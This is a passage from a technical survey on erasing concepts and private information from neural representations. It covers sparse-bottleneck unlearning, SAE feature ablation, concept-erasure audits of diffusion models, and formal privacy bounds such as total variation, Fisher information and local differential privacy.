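The erased codes therefore still depend on the dialect, though far less than the original vectors do, so the theorem's assumption of independence does not hold for them. On the sentiment task, all three types of probe had scored within about one point of the majority baseline, so someone relying on them alone could have missed the remaining dependence. The test can also miss it in small samples. With 1,000 vectors, it found no dependence in codes where it often found some with 5,000.

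## Deleting features and codes inside sparse bottlenecks

Concepts are hard to remove from ordinary representations partly because a network can spread them over the whole vector. Sparse and discrete bottlenecks could make removal easier, because if only a few features or codes stand for a concept, a developer could switch those off without retraining the model. This removes the concept only if all the information about it passes through the units that the developer controls and can't be recovered from the remaining units.

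### Disabling the codes for a class

Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023), in *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, tried this on image classifiers with a discrete key-value bottleneck. This is a lookup table whose entries each pair a key, which works like an address, with a value, which the network uses to make its prediction. The classifier works as follows:

1. A frozen, pretrained encoder turns the image into a vector.
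2. Fixed projections turn this vector into 256 shorter ones, one for each of 256 codebooks.
3. Each codebook holds 4,096 key-value pairs. The network finds the key or keys nearest to the shorter vector and retrieves their values.
4. The network averages the retrieved values to get its prediction.

The developer spreads the keys over the region where the training images' vectors lie, then freezes them. Training changes only the values, and each image changes only the few values it retrieves. Images of different classes tend to select different keys, so most of the learned information about a class is stored in a limited set of entries.

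To unlearn a class, Shah and colleagues run its training images through the network, record which keys the images select, and disable some or all of those keys by setting their distance to infinity. The images then select the nearest remaining keys, whose values mostly point to other classes. One version disables the keys that the class uses most often, and another disables every key that a random sample of its images uses.

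On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network recognized 96.5% of the test images in the chosen class before deletion. Disabling about 180,000 of its roughly one million pairs reduced this to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 92.6% to 92.9%. Both versions reduced accuracy on the chosen class to 0% on all four datasets and with both encoders tested, and accuracy on the other classes never changed by more than half a percent of its original value. SCRUB, a leading method that retrains the model, needed at least about 30 times as much computation.

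All these figures describe the network's outputs. The encoder is frozen, so it computes the same vector for each image as it did before the unlearning. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it may retain information about the class. In one of their baselines, a linear classifier trained on the same encoder's vectors, without the lookup table, recognized 96.9% of the test images in that class. Anyone who can read the encoder's vectors could still train such a classifier.

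The choice among the remaining keys can also reveal the class. Suppose a codebook has keys at 1, 2, 8 and 9, images of cats produce numbers near 1 or 2, and images of dogs produce numbers near 8 or 9. If the developer disables keys 1 and 2, every cat image selects key 8, while dog images select either 8 or 9. An image that selects key 8 is now more likely to be a cat than one that selects key 9. With 256 codebooks, an attacker could combine many such clues.

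This rerouting also prevents the method from removing a single photograph. If the developer disables only that photograph's keys, the model selects neighbouring keys, which usually belong to the same class.

Shah and colleagues also retrained the unlearned networks on the remaining classes for ten epochs, and accuracy on the deleted class stayed at 0%. This is weak evidence that the class can't be recovered, because the retraining data contained no examples of it. A proper relearning test would include a few.

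The second test checked whether an outsider could tell that the network had ever trained on the deleted class. The network was trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then unlearned one of them until its losses on that class resembled its losses on the class left out of training. Using these losses, a simple classifier told the two classes apart with 53.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But the classifier had only one loss value per image and no access to the encoder's vectors.

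### Deleting words from a translation model

In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) applied the same idea to language. They trained T5-small, a language model, to translate books from English into French, with a codebook of 25,000 codes in one of its early layers. For each token, the model replaces the activation with the sum of the eight most similar codes. The codebook comes after the point where the layer adds its input back in, so no information can bypass it at that layer. They trained the model and the codebook together to make it harder to remove the codebook and restore the original behaviour.

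To delete a word such as "love", they took 500 sentences containing it and made copies that replaced it with an unrelated word. They then deleted the codes that the model used significantly more often for the originals, which made up at most 0.83% of the codebook.

The table shows the change in BLEU as a percentage of the model's gain from training on this task. A change of −100% means the whole gain is lost.

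| Deleted word | Sentences with the word | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Love | −113% | −38% |
| Julien | −113% | −66% |
| Captain | −72% | −10% |
| Wish | −145% | −88% |
| White | −157% | −10% |

Deletion always damaged sentences containing the word more than other sentences, but deleting "Julien" or "wish" also removed most of the model's gain on the other sentences. Deleting "love" also worsened translations of sentences with "like". Wu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that related content was removed too.

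Even when the model translates a word poorly, the codes may still identify it. In one example, the model translated a sentence about Julien as if it were about "M. Rochester" after 133 deletions. The remaining codes apparently still indicated that a man's name belonged there.

The remaining codes also have more than enough capacity to identify a token, which takes about 15 bits. Choosing eight codes out of 25,000 allows about 102 bits per token, and deleting 0.83% of the codes lowers this limit by only about 0.1 bits. If "Julien" usually leads to the same substitute codes, a new decoder could learn to recognize them.

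Wu and colleagues say that ReLU and sparsity make it harder to reconstruct the input from the features. They report no inversion attack to support this, and no probing or relearning test.

### What remains after an SAE edit

Developers usually add a sparse autoencoder to a model that has already been trained, and the standard way of editing with one lets part of the activation bypass the sparse code. Let h be the activation, z_q the strength of feature q and d_q the direction that this feature contributes. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation as

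ĥ = b + Σ z_q d_q

where b is a constant vector. The reconstruction residual is r = h − ĥ, the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To ablate a set of features S, the developer sets their strengths to zero and adds the residual back:

h′ = b + Σ_{q not in S} z_q d_q + r = h − Σ_{q in S} z_q d_q

The edit therefore amounts to subtracting a few vectors from the original activation. Everything else stays, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so the sparse code's limited capacity does not limit what can be recovered from the edited activation.

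In an invented example, the first entry of an activation is 3 when a text mentions a certain person and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder reconstructs the activation (3, 2, 1) as (2.7, 1.8, 0), because an L1 penalty has shrunk its two features and it has no feature for the third entry. The residual is (0.3, 0.2, 1). Ablating the first feature and adding the residual back gives (0.3, 2, 1). A probe with a threshold of 1.5 on the first entry no longer detects the person, but a new probe could learn to distinguish 0.3 from 0.

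Leaving out the residual would close this path, but Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that replacing the activation with its reconstruction made the model worse on unrelated text even before they removed any features.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed by fixing SAE features could be restored, mostly through the residual, while those features stayed fixed.

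### Testing ablation with old probes

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, developed two tests for comparing autoencoders. In the first, based on an earlier method called SHIFT, they train a linear probe on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe learns a mixture of gender and profession. They then ablate the features behind the unwanted signal and test the probe on biographies with all four combinations of the two.

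To choose the features, they estimate how much each one contributes to a probe with weights P:

(d_q · P) × (average strength with the concept − average strength without it)

The table gives the probe's accuracy before and after ablation, for the best autoencoder in each case. For the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the ablation removed profession instead of gender because the biased probe relied mainly on profession.

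| Model and professions | Signal removed | Accuracy on removed signal (%) | Accuracy on the other signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Gender | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Gender | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Profession | 86 → 65 | 64 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Profession | 80 → 55 | 69 → 94 |

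Ablation can stop an existing probe from using an unwanted signal. But Karvonen and colleagues trained their probe before the ablation and did not train a new one afterwards, so the fall in gender accuracy to 52% doesn't show that the ablation removed the gender information. The old probe in the invented example failed in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues were measuring the quality of autoencoders, and they don't present the results as evidence of complete erasure.

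The second test, targeted probe perturbation, uses texts from several classes and a separate probe for each class. An autoencoder scores well if ablating the features for one class lowers the accuracy of that class's probe without affecting the others. One version also has a language model check that the chosen features are meaningful. Without that check, an autoencoder with random, untrained weights did relatively well. About 9,000 of its features were active at once to represent an activation of only 2,304 numbers, so it was not sparse. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has isolated a concept in a few meaningful features.

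### Finding features for one person

A request to delete one person's data is harder than removing a broad concept such as gender. Zehavi and colleagues argue that ordinary autoencoders are badly suited to it because of how they are rewarded. Suppose that an activation is the sum of uncorrelated components, that component j has average squared length E_j, and that the autoencoder captures a fraction C_j of it. Under some further simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction loss is

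Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

Capturing a given fraction of a large component therefore reduces the loss more than capturing the same fraction of a small one. In a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in background text had about 329 times as much variance as the three strongest directions that remained in texts about the people to be forgotten after the background directions were removed. With a gap this large, giving one person a separate feature reduces an autoencoder's loss only a little.

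The SCALPEL method adds a contrastive loss that rewards similar codes for different texts about the same person and different codes for background text. It then subtracts the features that respond much more strongly to that person than to background text.

The researchers tested SCALPEL on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, using three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the tuning runs, they scored each method by the average probability of the correct answer on questions to keep, minus the average on questions to forget. On Qwen, SCALPEL scored 0.53 and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.07. Two methods that change the model's weights scored 0.51 and 0.53.

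Zehavi and colleagues warn that knowledge can return after a little further training, but they did not test SCALPEL for this or train new probes on the edited activations. They also state that SCALPEL does not erase the trace of the knowledge in the model's parameters. Rounding the weights can undo unlearning that changed them only slightly, and SCALPEL doesn't change them at all. It filters the activation at the fourth layer from the end, so the hidden states in earlier layers match the original model's. Anyone who controls the software can turn the filter off.

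### A suppressed feature in a small network

In a large language model, nobody knows exactly where a concept is stored. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, therefore studied a network small enough to trace every feature. Its input x has 16 features, each present 10% of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses them into four numbers and then tries to rebuild all 16:

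h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Sixteen features share four dimensions. In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues set the encoder E so that features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, and kept it fixed throughout. They first trained the rest of the network to rebuild the input. When they continued training with a penalty on the output for B, that output fell almost to zero.

ReLU hides what happened inside. Before ReLU, an input containing only B with strength m gives the score qm + b_B, where b_B is the bias for B's output and q measures how strongly B affects that output. An input containing only A gives −qm + b_B. As an invented example, let q = 1, m = 0.5 and b_B = −1.2:

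| Input | Score before ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with bias restored to 0 | Absolute value of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Neither | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Restoring the bias makes the output respond to B again. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also raises the output for B, but the output is even higher when B is absent. Someone who tested only inputs with B might therefore wrongly conclude that the feature had returned.

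Samanta and colleagues observed both effects in 100 trained networks. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, so guessing gives 0.5. After suppression, the AUROC was 0.505. Restoring the saved bias raised it to 0.815, while taking the absolute value lowered it to 0.159. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

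Recovery was only partial because the other features interfere with the score for B. A and B also cancel each other out, so an input with A at strength 0.3 and no B has the same hidden vector as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if the other features are equal. No readout could tell these two inputs apart even before the suppression.

The shared axis also means that erasing B damages A. In these networks, LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A, whereas suppressing the output did not affect A.

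Restoring the bias worked because the encoder was frozen, which kept the hidden vector unchanged. The results were very different when Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train too. The table gives the AUROC for detecting B in each case. The last two columns use gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear probe:

| Encoder during suppression | Bias restored | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Nonlinear probe, noise added |
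|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Trainable | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

With a trainable encoder, B's contribution to the hidden vector shrank to about a hundredth of its original size. Restoring the bias no longer helped recover B, and a linear probe found almost no trace of it, but the nonlinear probe still detected it. Noise at 10% of the hidden vector's typical size hid what was left.

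B's contribution shrank just as much without the penalty on its output, when Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs. B appears independently of the other features, so in a crowded hidden vector it only disturbs their reconstruction, and the network reduces the error by shrinking B's contribution. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution did not shrink.

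Even a tiny output can remain informative. In networks with GELU instead of ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC stayed at 0.851. GELU shrank the signal without reducing it to zero, so rescaling the output would make it visible again.

Samanta and colleagues note that restoring the old bias requires a saved copy of the earlier model. But in the ReLU network, any large enough bias would reveal the order of the hidden scores. The experiments used synthetic inputs and known features, so they show that silent outputs can hide recoverable information, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

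### Auditing erased image generators

Developers also try to remove concepts from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning noise into a picture that fits a text prompt. They usually check the result by prompting for the concept and seeing whether it appears. Lu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model may only be steered away from a concept and still be able to generate it.

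Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for such cases. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with versions in which one of six methods had erased one of 13 concepts, and identified features that responded to the concept more weakly in the erased model than in the original. They then added a fixed direction, built from the original model's responses, to the erased model's activations while it generated images, without changing the prompts or weights.

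The audit covered 67 of the 78 combinations of concept and method, because the other 11 had too few suitable test images. About a fifth of all candidate images failed the erasure check without any intervention. Shi and colleagues counted a combination as recovered if an automatic detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than after adding a random direction.

The audit had two versions, which intervened at different places in the model. The counts below use whichever version did better for each combination, and the percentages come from the version that recovered more combinations overall.

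| Concept type | Combinations recovered | Concept detected, original model (%) | Concept detected, erased model with added direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 100 | 68 |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 91 | 66 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 | 71 | 24 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 94 | 17 |

The autoencoder's features may have represented brushwork poorly, so the low rates for styles don't show that the erasure methods removed styles more thoroughly. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept, without using the autoencoder, raised detection of styles to 37%.

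High rates are also hard to interpret, because the added directions came from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that these directions could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The directions may therefore have supplied the concept, so the results don't show how much of it the erased model had kept. Applying the same directions to a model trained without the concept would help show whether it came from the directions or from the erased model.

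The detector could also give misleading results. Some images had the texture of cat fur but no cat, and some erased bicycles came back as repeated frames that crowded out the person in the prompt. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also passed a check that the image still resembled the intended scene.

Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory, partly because they had seen results on the test images before settling some details of the method. They therefore fixed the procedure and generated new images for one case, cats erased with a method called UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 after adding a random direction. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rate is 15%, down from 76% in the main experiment, and falls short of the audit's 20-point threshold. A separate comparison on the same case suggests that the choice of features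 matters a great deal, since features selected by another method produced cats in 21 of 48 images and the audit's own features in 8.

Human judges gave a somewhat more favourable result for cats. They found a recognizable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 sampled images with the added direction and in 1 of 20 controls. The other new test used a different image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, from which developers had erased the English springer, a breed of dog. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the added direction and 8 of 48 with a random one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

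## What would count as a guarantee

In the FLUX test, an added direction barely brought back the English springer. The developers may have removed the breed from the model, or the added direction may have been the wrong one. One failed attack isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

People use "cannot be recovered" for claims of very different strength. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest. M is the procedure that turns an input x into its representation Z, and C is the concept to hide. The baseline is the accuracy of the best guess of C made without Z.

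| Claim | Formal version |
|---|---|
| One attack failed | On test data, one predictor f is right about C no more often than the baseline |
| A retrained attack failed | The same holds for a predictor trained on the defended representations |
| No predictor in a class succeeds | For every f in a class V, the average loss is at least that of the best constant guess |
| No predictor succeeds on average | For every f, Pr[f(Z) = C] is at most the baseline plus a small η |
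| No predictor succeeds on any input | For all inputs x and x′ and every set O of outputs, Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O], with a small ε |

The order is rough because the strength of a claim about a class of predictors, V, depends on which predictors V contains. Linear guardedness covers every linear predictor, but retrained neural networks regularly recovered gender from linearly guarded vectors. If V contains every program that could finish in a feasible time, the same kind of claim describes encryption.

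A code can leak little on average and still fully expose a few people. Suppose it reveals a yes-or-no diagnosis for one patient in a thousand and nothing about the others. If yes and no are equally likely, the attacker's average accuracy rises only from 50% to 50.05%. The guarantee in the last row of the table rules this out by comparing every pair of inputs. It has to compare pairs because no defence can stop a lucky guess. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* that an attacker who always answers x is right whenever the input is x.

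Most published defences support only the first two claims. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Eguard, a network that transforms text embeddings before storage. Training lowers an estimate of the mutual information between the text and the new embedding while keeping the embedding useful. Liu and colleagues report that Eguard protected over 95% of tokens from inversion. They also tested an adaptive attacker who holds the defence network and trains a new inverter on its outputs. This is the right test, but it does not prove a bound. Eguard gives each embedding one fixed output, so however low the estimate gets, the true mutual information falls only if different texts end up with the same output.

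### When a concept is completely gone

Erasure of a concept is perfect when the representation has the same distribution for every value of the concept. This is the same condition as I(Z; C) = 0. If two distributions P and Q don't quite coincide, their total variation distance measures the gap:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same z. Suppose a code has four possible values. Patients with diabetes get them with probabilities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and other patients with probabilities 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4. The attacker's best strategy is to answer "diabetes" for the first two values and "no diabetes" for the others, which is right for 70% of each group. In general, with even odds, the best possible accuracy is

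(1 + TV) / 2

If the more common of two classes has population share p, no attacker, however powerful, can predict the class with accuracy above p + (1 − p) · TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two classes' distributions of representations.

Matching the class means guarantees little by this measure. In the example where the concept was the product of two numbers, the two classes had equal means but no vectors in common, so their total variation distance was 1.

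Probes can only give a lower bound on this distance. A probe that is right 56% of the time on balanced classes proves that the distance is at least 0.12. An upper bound requires knowing how the system produces its representations, such as how much noise it adds or which inputs it merges by design.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much other information can survive. Under perfect erasure, the limit is H(X | C), as in the formula of Simai and colleagues. Keeping more has a price:

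I(Z; C) ≥ I(Z; X) − H(X | C)

In the product example, H(X | C) is one bit, so a code that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about the concept.

Keeping only the first number reaches the limit there because it splits both classes evenly. If the two vectors in one class were equally likely and those in the other had probabilities of 90% and 10%, no such code would give both classes the same distribution of outputs. The eraser would then have to randomize some outputs, which loses extra information.

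The proofs assume a finite list of possible vectors, known probabilities, and no vector that occurs in both groups. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. On word vectors and OpenAI embeddings, their method leaked less than the alternatives they tested, but the exact guarantee doesn't cover those results.

### The limit set by correlation

Sometimes the information needed for a task also reveals the concept to be erased. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons and equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the people are either female nurses or male surgeons. A company wants a representation that keeps profession and hides gender. Anyone who can read the profession can guess "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons and be right 80% of the time. Even a single bit that records only profession leaks this much, so no architecture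 that keeps profession can avoid it.

If a classifier recovers the profession with accuracy a, an attacker can guess the gender with accuracy of at least

0.8 − (1 − a)

because each mistake about the profession spoils at most one correct guess. At 95% task accuracy, gender is therefore recoverable at 75% or better.

Requiring perfect erasure instead limits accuracy on the task. A classifier that uses the erased representation must then label the same share of women and men as nurses. In the data, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, assuming the pattern is symmetric. If the classifier labels half of each group as nurses, it must get at least 30% of each group wrong. Any other share between 20% and 80% gives the same minimum average error, and shares outside that range give a higher one. So no classifier using this representation can identify the profession correctly more than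 70% of the time.

A company that needs the profession can aim for a weaker condition, I(Z; C | Y) = 0, where Y is the task label. The representation then reveals nothing about gender beyond what the profession reveals. A probe's score therefore counts as an additional leak only if it is above 80%, rather than above 50%.

### A floor under the reconstruction error

For images and other continuous inputs, a designer may want to prove that every reconstruction must be inaccurate. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization for Collaborative Inference Systems*, study networks split between a user's device and a server. Let ξ be the smallest average squared error per entry that any attacker can achieve. They prove that

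ξ ≥ exp(2h(X | Z) / d) / (2πe)

where d is the number of entries in the input and h(X | Z) is the conditional differential entropy, which measures in natural units how spread out the possible inputs are once the attacker has seen Z. The attacker's best reconstruction is the average of those possible inputs, and its error is their variance. For a given variance, a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy, so high entropy forces a high variance.

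For example, if an evenly spread number is rounded with step δ, the attacker knows only which interval of width δ it came from. The entropy is then ln δ, and the formula gives a lower bound of about δ²/17 on the attacker's mean squared error. The true minimum is δ²/12, so the bound is fairly tight.

The bound guarantees nothing when the representation determines even one continuous direction of the input exactly. Suppose the input is two independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1, and a bottleneck passes on the first and deletes the second. Nobody can recover the second number, so the average error can't fall below ½. But the attacker knows the first number exactly, so the conditional entropy is minus infinity and the bound is zero.

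Xia and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_p to the features. They model the features before the noise as a mixture of Gaussian clusters with weights π_i and covariances Σ_i, which gives

h(X | Z) ≥ h(X) − Σ π_i [−ln π_i + ½ ln(|Σ_i + Σ_p| / |Σ_p|)]

As the noise shrinks to zero, the subtracted term grows without limit and the floor disappears. Even with noise, the formula doesn't give an actual floor for photographs, because nobody can calculate h(X) for them. Xia and colleagues replace h(X) with a constant they chose and call the result relative. They can train a network to increase it, but they can't say what error it guarantees.

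Their experiments therefore measure what trained attacks achieve. The attackers had full access to the network and its training images. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the results for new images were:

| Defence | Classifier accuracy (%) | Squared error of decoder attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 0.0014 |
| Narrow layer with eight channels | 90.9 | 0.0041 |
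| Narrow layer, noise and entropy training | 90.7 | 0.0058 |
| The same with adversarial training | 87.6 | 0.0355 |

At an error of 0.0041, a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the brightness range, so the narrow layer alone hid very little.

### Fisher-information bounds

Maeng and colleagues derive a floor from the encoder's sensitivity to its input. They study instance encoding, which means transforming each data item before sharing it, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the encoder's output. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, the Fisher information matrix is

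F(x) = JᵀJ / σ²

A large entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix means that a small change in the corresponding pixel shifts the output by a lot relative to the noise. The average of the diagonal entries is called the diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL).

An older result, the Cramér–Rao bound, guarantees a squared error of at least 1/dFIL per entry, but only against unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions average to the true input over many draws of the noise. Real attackers are biased because they know what typical inputs look like and pull their guesses towards them. Suppose dFIL is 100 and the inputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Cramér–Rao bound is then 0.01, but an attacker who ignores the representation and always guesses the average input has a squared error of only 0.0025 per entry.

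Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which covers biased attackers as well:

average error ≥ 1 / (E[dFIL] + P)

P measures how much the attacker knows from the distribution of inputs alone. For the Gaussian inputs in the example, it is 1/0.05² = 400, so the floor is 1/500 = 0.002. The floor holds even if the attacker knows the encoder and the distribution and has unlimited computing power, as long as the attacker doesn't know the noise that the encoder drew. It requires a smooth network, so ReLU has to be replaced with something like GELU. The floor is an average, so some inputs may be much easier to reconstruct.

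For real images, P has to be estimated, and a bad estimate can produce a false guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the estimated lower bound on error held when Maeng and colleagues first added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the data. With a standard deviation of 0.01, an attack achieved an error below the estimated bound.

Maeng and colleagues count the image with added noise as the input, so their floor applies to error against that noisy image. Even a perfect copy of the original photograph would have an error of 0.25² = 0.0625 against it, so a floor below 0.0625 doesn't rule out perfect recovery of the photograph.

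A good dFIL score does not guarantee that a particular attribute is protected either. In one test, a classifier split late in the network kept 92.4% accuracy at a dFIL of only 0.1, compared with 92.7% originally, so the image's class clearly survived. Splitting the network near its input at the same dFIL reduced accuracy to 74.4%, and to 10.7% without special training, which is close to guessing among ten classes. dFIL is an average over the input's values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so a dFIL of 0.1 means the total information is about 307. If all of it concerned one direction in pixel space, an attacker could estimate the image's position along that direction to within about 0.06.

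### A floor without noise

The van Trees floor is zero for an encoder without noise, even one that deletes half its input. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, improve on it by treating each direction separately:

average error ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[F] + S)⁻¹)

S is the matrix version of P, and Tr adds up the diagonal. Suppose that an encoder provides information of 100 about one direction and 1 about another, and that the attacker knows almost nothing beforehand. The earlier formula averages the two values and gives a floor of about 0.02. The new one averages their inverses and gives (0.01 + 1)/2, or about 0.5, so precise knowledge of one direction doesn't make up for ignorance of the other.

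For an encoder without noise, only directions that it discards for essentially every input count. If the columns of U span those directions, the floor is

(1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹)

This gives a floor of exactly ½, the correct answer, for the bottleneck that keeps one Gaussian number and deletes the other. A deterministic bottleneck can therefore have a guarantee. But the floor drops to zero if each direction gets through for at least some inputs. This would usually happen with a top-k layer that keeps different entries for different images, even though it discards most of each image's entries.

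Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds on digits and small photographs, and no attack beat them. For Gaussian inputs and linear encoders, the best possible attack exactly matched the bound. For deep encoders, the bound was often far below what attacks achieved, so either the bound is loose or the attacks were weak. In the tests without noise, they treated a direction as discarded if its average sensitivity was less than 0.0001 times the largest. An attacker with exact outputs could amplify such a weak signal, so bounds calculated this way are estimates.

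Squared error is a poor measure of what people care about in a picture, so Hwang and colleagues derived similar floors for LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. These floors also held but were looser. None of these floors protects a chosen attribute, which would need its own proven bound.

### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy makes the strongest claim in the ranking. Each user randomizes their own data before sending it. The randomizing procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set O of outputs,

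Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

An attacker who considers x and x′ equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the probability of a correct guess is at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Highest possible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 99.995 |

A simple procedure for a yes-or-no question reaches the limit for ε = 1. The user sends the true answer with probability 73.1% and the false one otherwise. The guarantee already covers any computation the attacker performs, so no later computation can weaken it.

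A deterministic bottleneck can't satisfy this definition for any finite ε unless its output is constant. Suppose it sends x to the code z and x′ to a different code, and let O contain only z. Then Pr[M(x) ∈ O] is 1 and Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] is 0, so the definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0. Making the code sparser or coarser doesn't help, because even a single bit that is 0 for some texts and 1 for others distinguishes some pair of texts with certainty. That bit still can't identify one text among a million, by the counting bound of 2^B/M. Failing the definition therefore means that some pair of inputs has no protection, but not that the code reveals everything.

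A common relaxation allows an extra probability δ:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ

The same pair of texts requires δ = 1, and every procedure satisfies the condition when δ = 1, including one that publishes the input.

### What the noise costs

Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier across five clients and a server. When every client added enough noise for differential privacy with ε = 2 and a small δ, accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73%.

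Designers can keep embeddings more useful by protecting only some information. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARSE, a method that lets the user name a concept to protect, such as diseases or personal names. SPARSE removes the words for that concept from sample sentences and learns which entries of the embedding help a classifier tell the original sentences from the edited ones. It then adds more noise to those entries and less to the others.

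The table shows how many sensitive words Vec2Text recovered and how useful the embeddings remained. STS12 tests whether embeddings capture sentence similarity, and FiQA tests search on financial questions.

| ε | STS12, words recovered (%) | STS12, task score | FiQA, words recovered (%) | FiQA, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 47.5 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 33.9 |
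| 20 | 37.0 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 65.3 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 14.9 |

Mild noise barely reduces usefulness but leaves most of the leak in place. Noise strong enough to cut recovery below 10% removes more than half of the usefulness on both tasks. SPARSE does better than noise spread evenly over all entries, which at ε = 10 on STS12 left 22.3% of the words recoverable with a task score of only 60.7.

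SPARSE satisfies a metric version of the definition, in which the factor is e^(ε·d(x, x′)) and d is a distance between embeddings, so the values of ε in this table don't mean what they do in the plain definition. Similar texts are hard to tell apart, but distant ones get little protection. At ε = 10 and a distance of 1, the factor is about 22,000. The distance also gives more weight to differences in directions that get little noise, so the guarantee is weaker there. Tsai and colleagues describe their guarantee as equivalent to that of even noise up to constant factors, but with the settings they give, the constant can be as large as 1,000. If the learned selection misses an entry that carries the concept, the formal guarantee gives that entry practically no protection.

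The measured protection also depends on the attack. At ε = 5, Vec2Text recovered 4.3% of the sensitive words on STS12, but a much simpler network that only predicts which words occur recovered 17.6%. On clinical notes at ε = 10, SPARSE reduced recovery of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%. A coin toss would be right about half the time, so the attack often failed to produce the right word, and the embedding may still reveal the patient's sex.

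### Encodings that others can learn from

*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) makes precise why adding noise to a general-purpose embedding makes it less useful. In its setting, an owner encodes a training set and publishes the result so that others can train accurate models on it. An encoding that turns everything into zero is perfectly private but useless, so the question is whether any useful encoding can hide which of two examples went into it.

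One theorem shows that if a learner can use an encoding to reach even 51% accuracy on a family of simple tasks, some attacker can distinguish two datasets that differ in a single example. The attacker's guaranteed advantage over guessing is only about 1/(3n) for n examples, or 0.03 percentage points for a thousand. This rules out privacy of cryptographic strength for such encodings, but not every useful kind of privacy.

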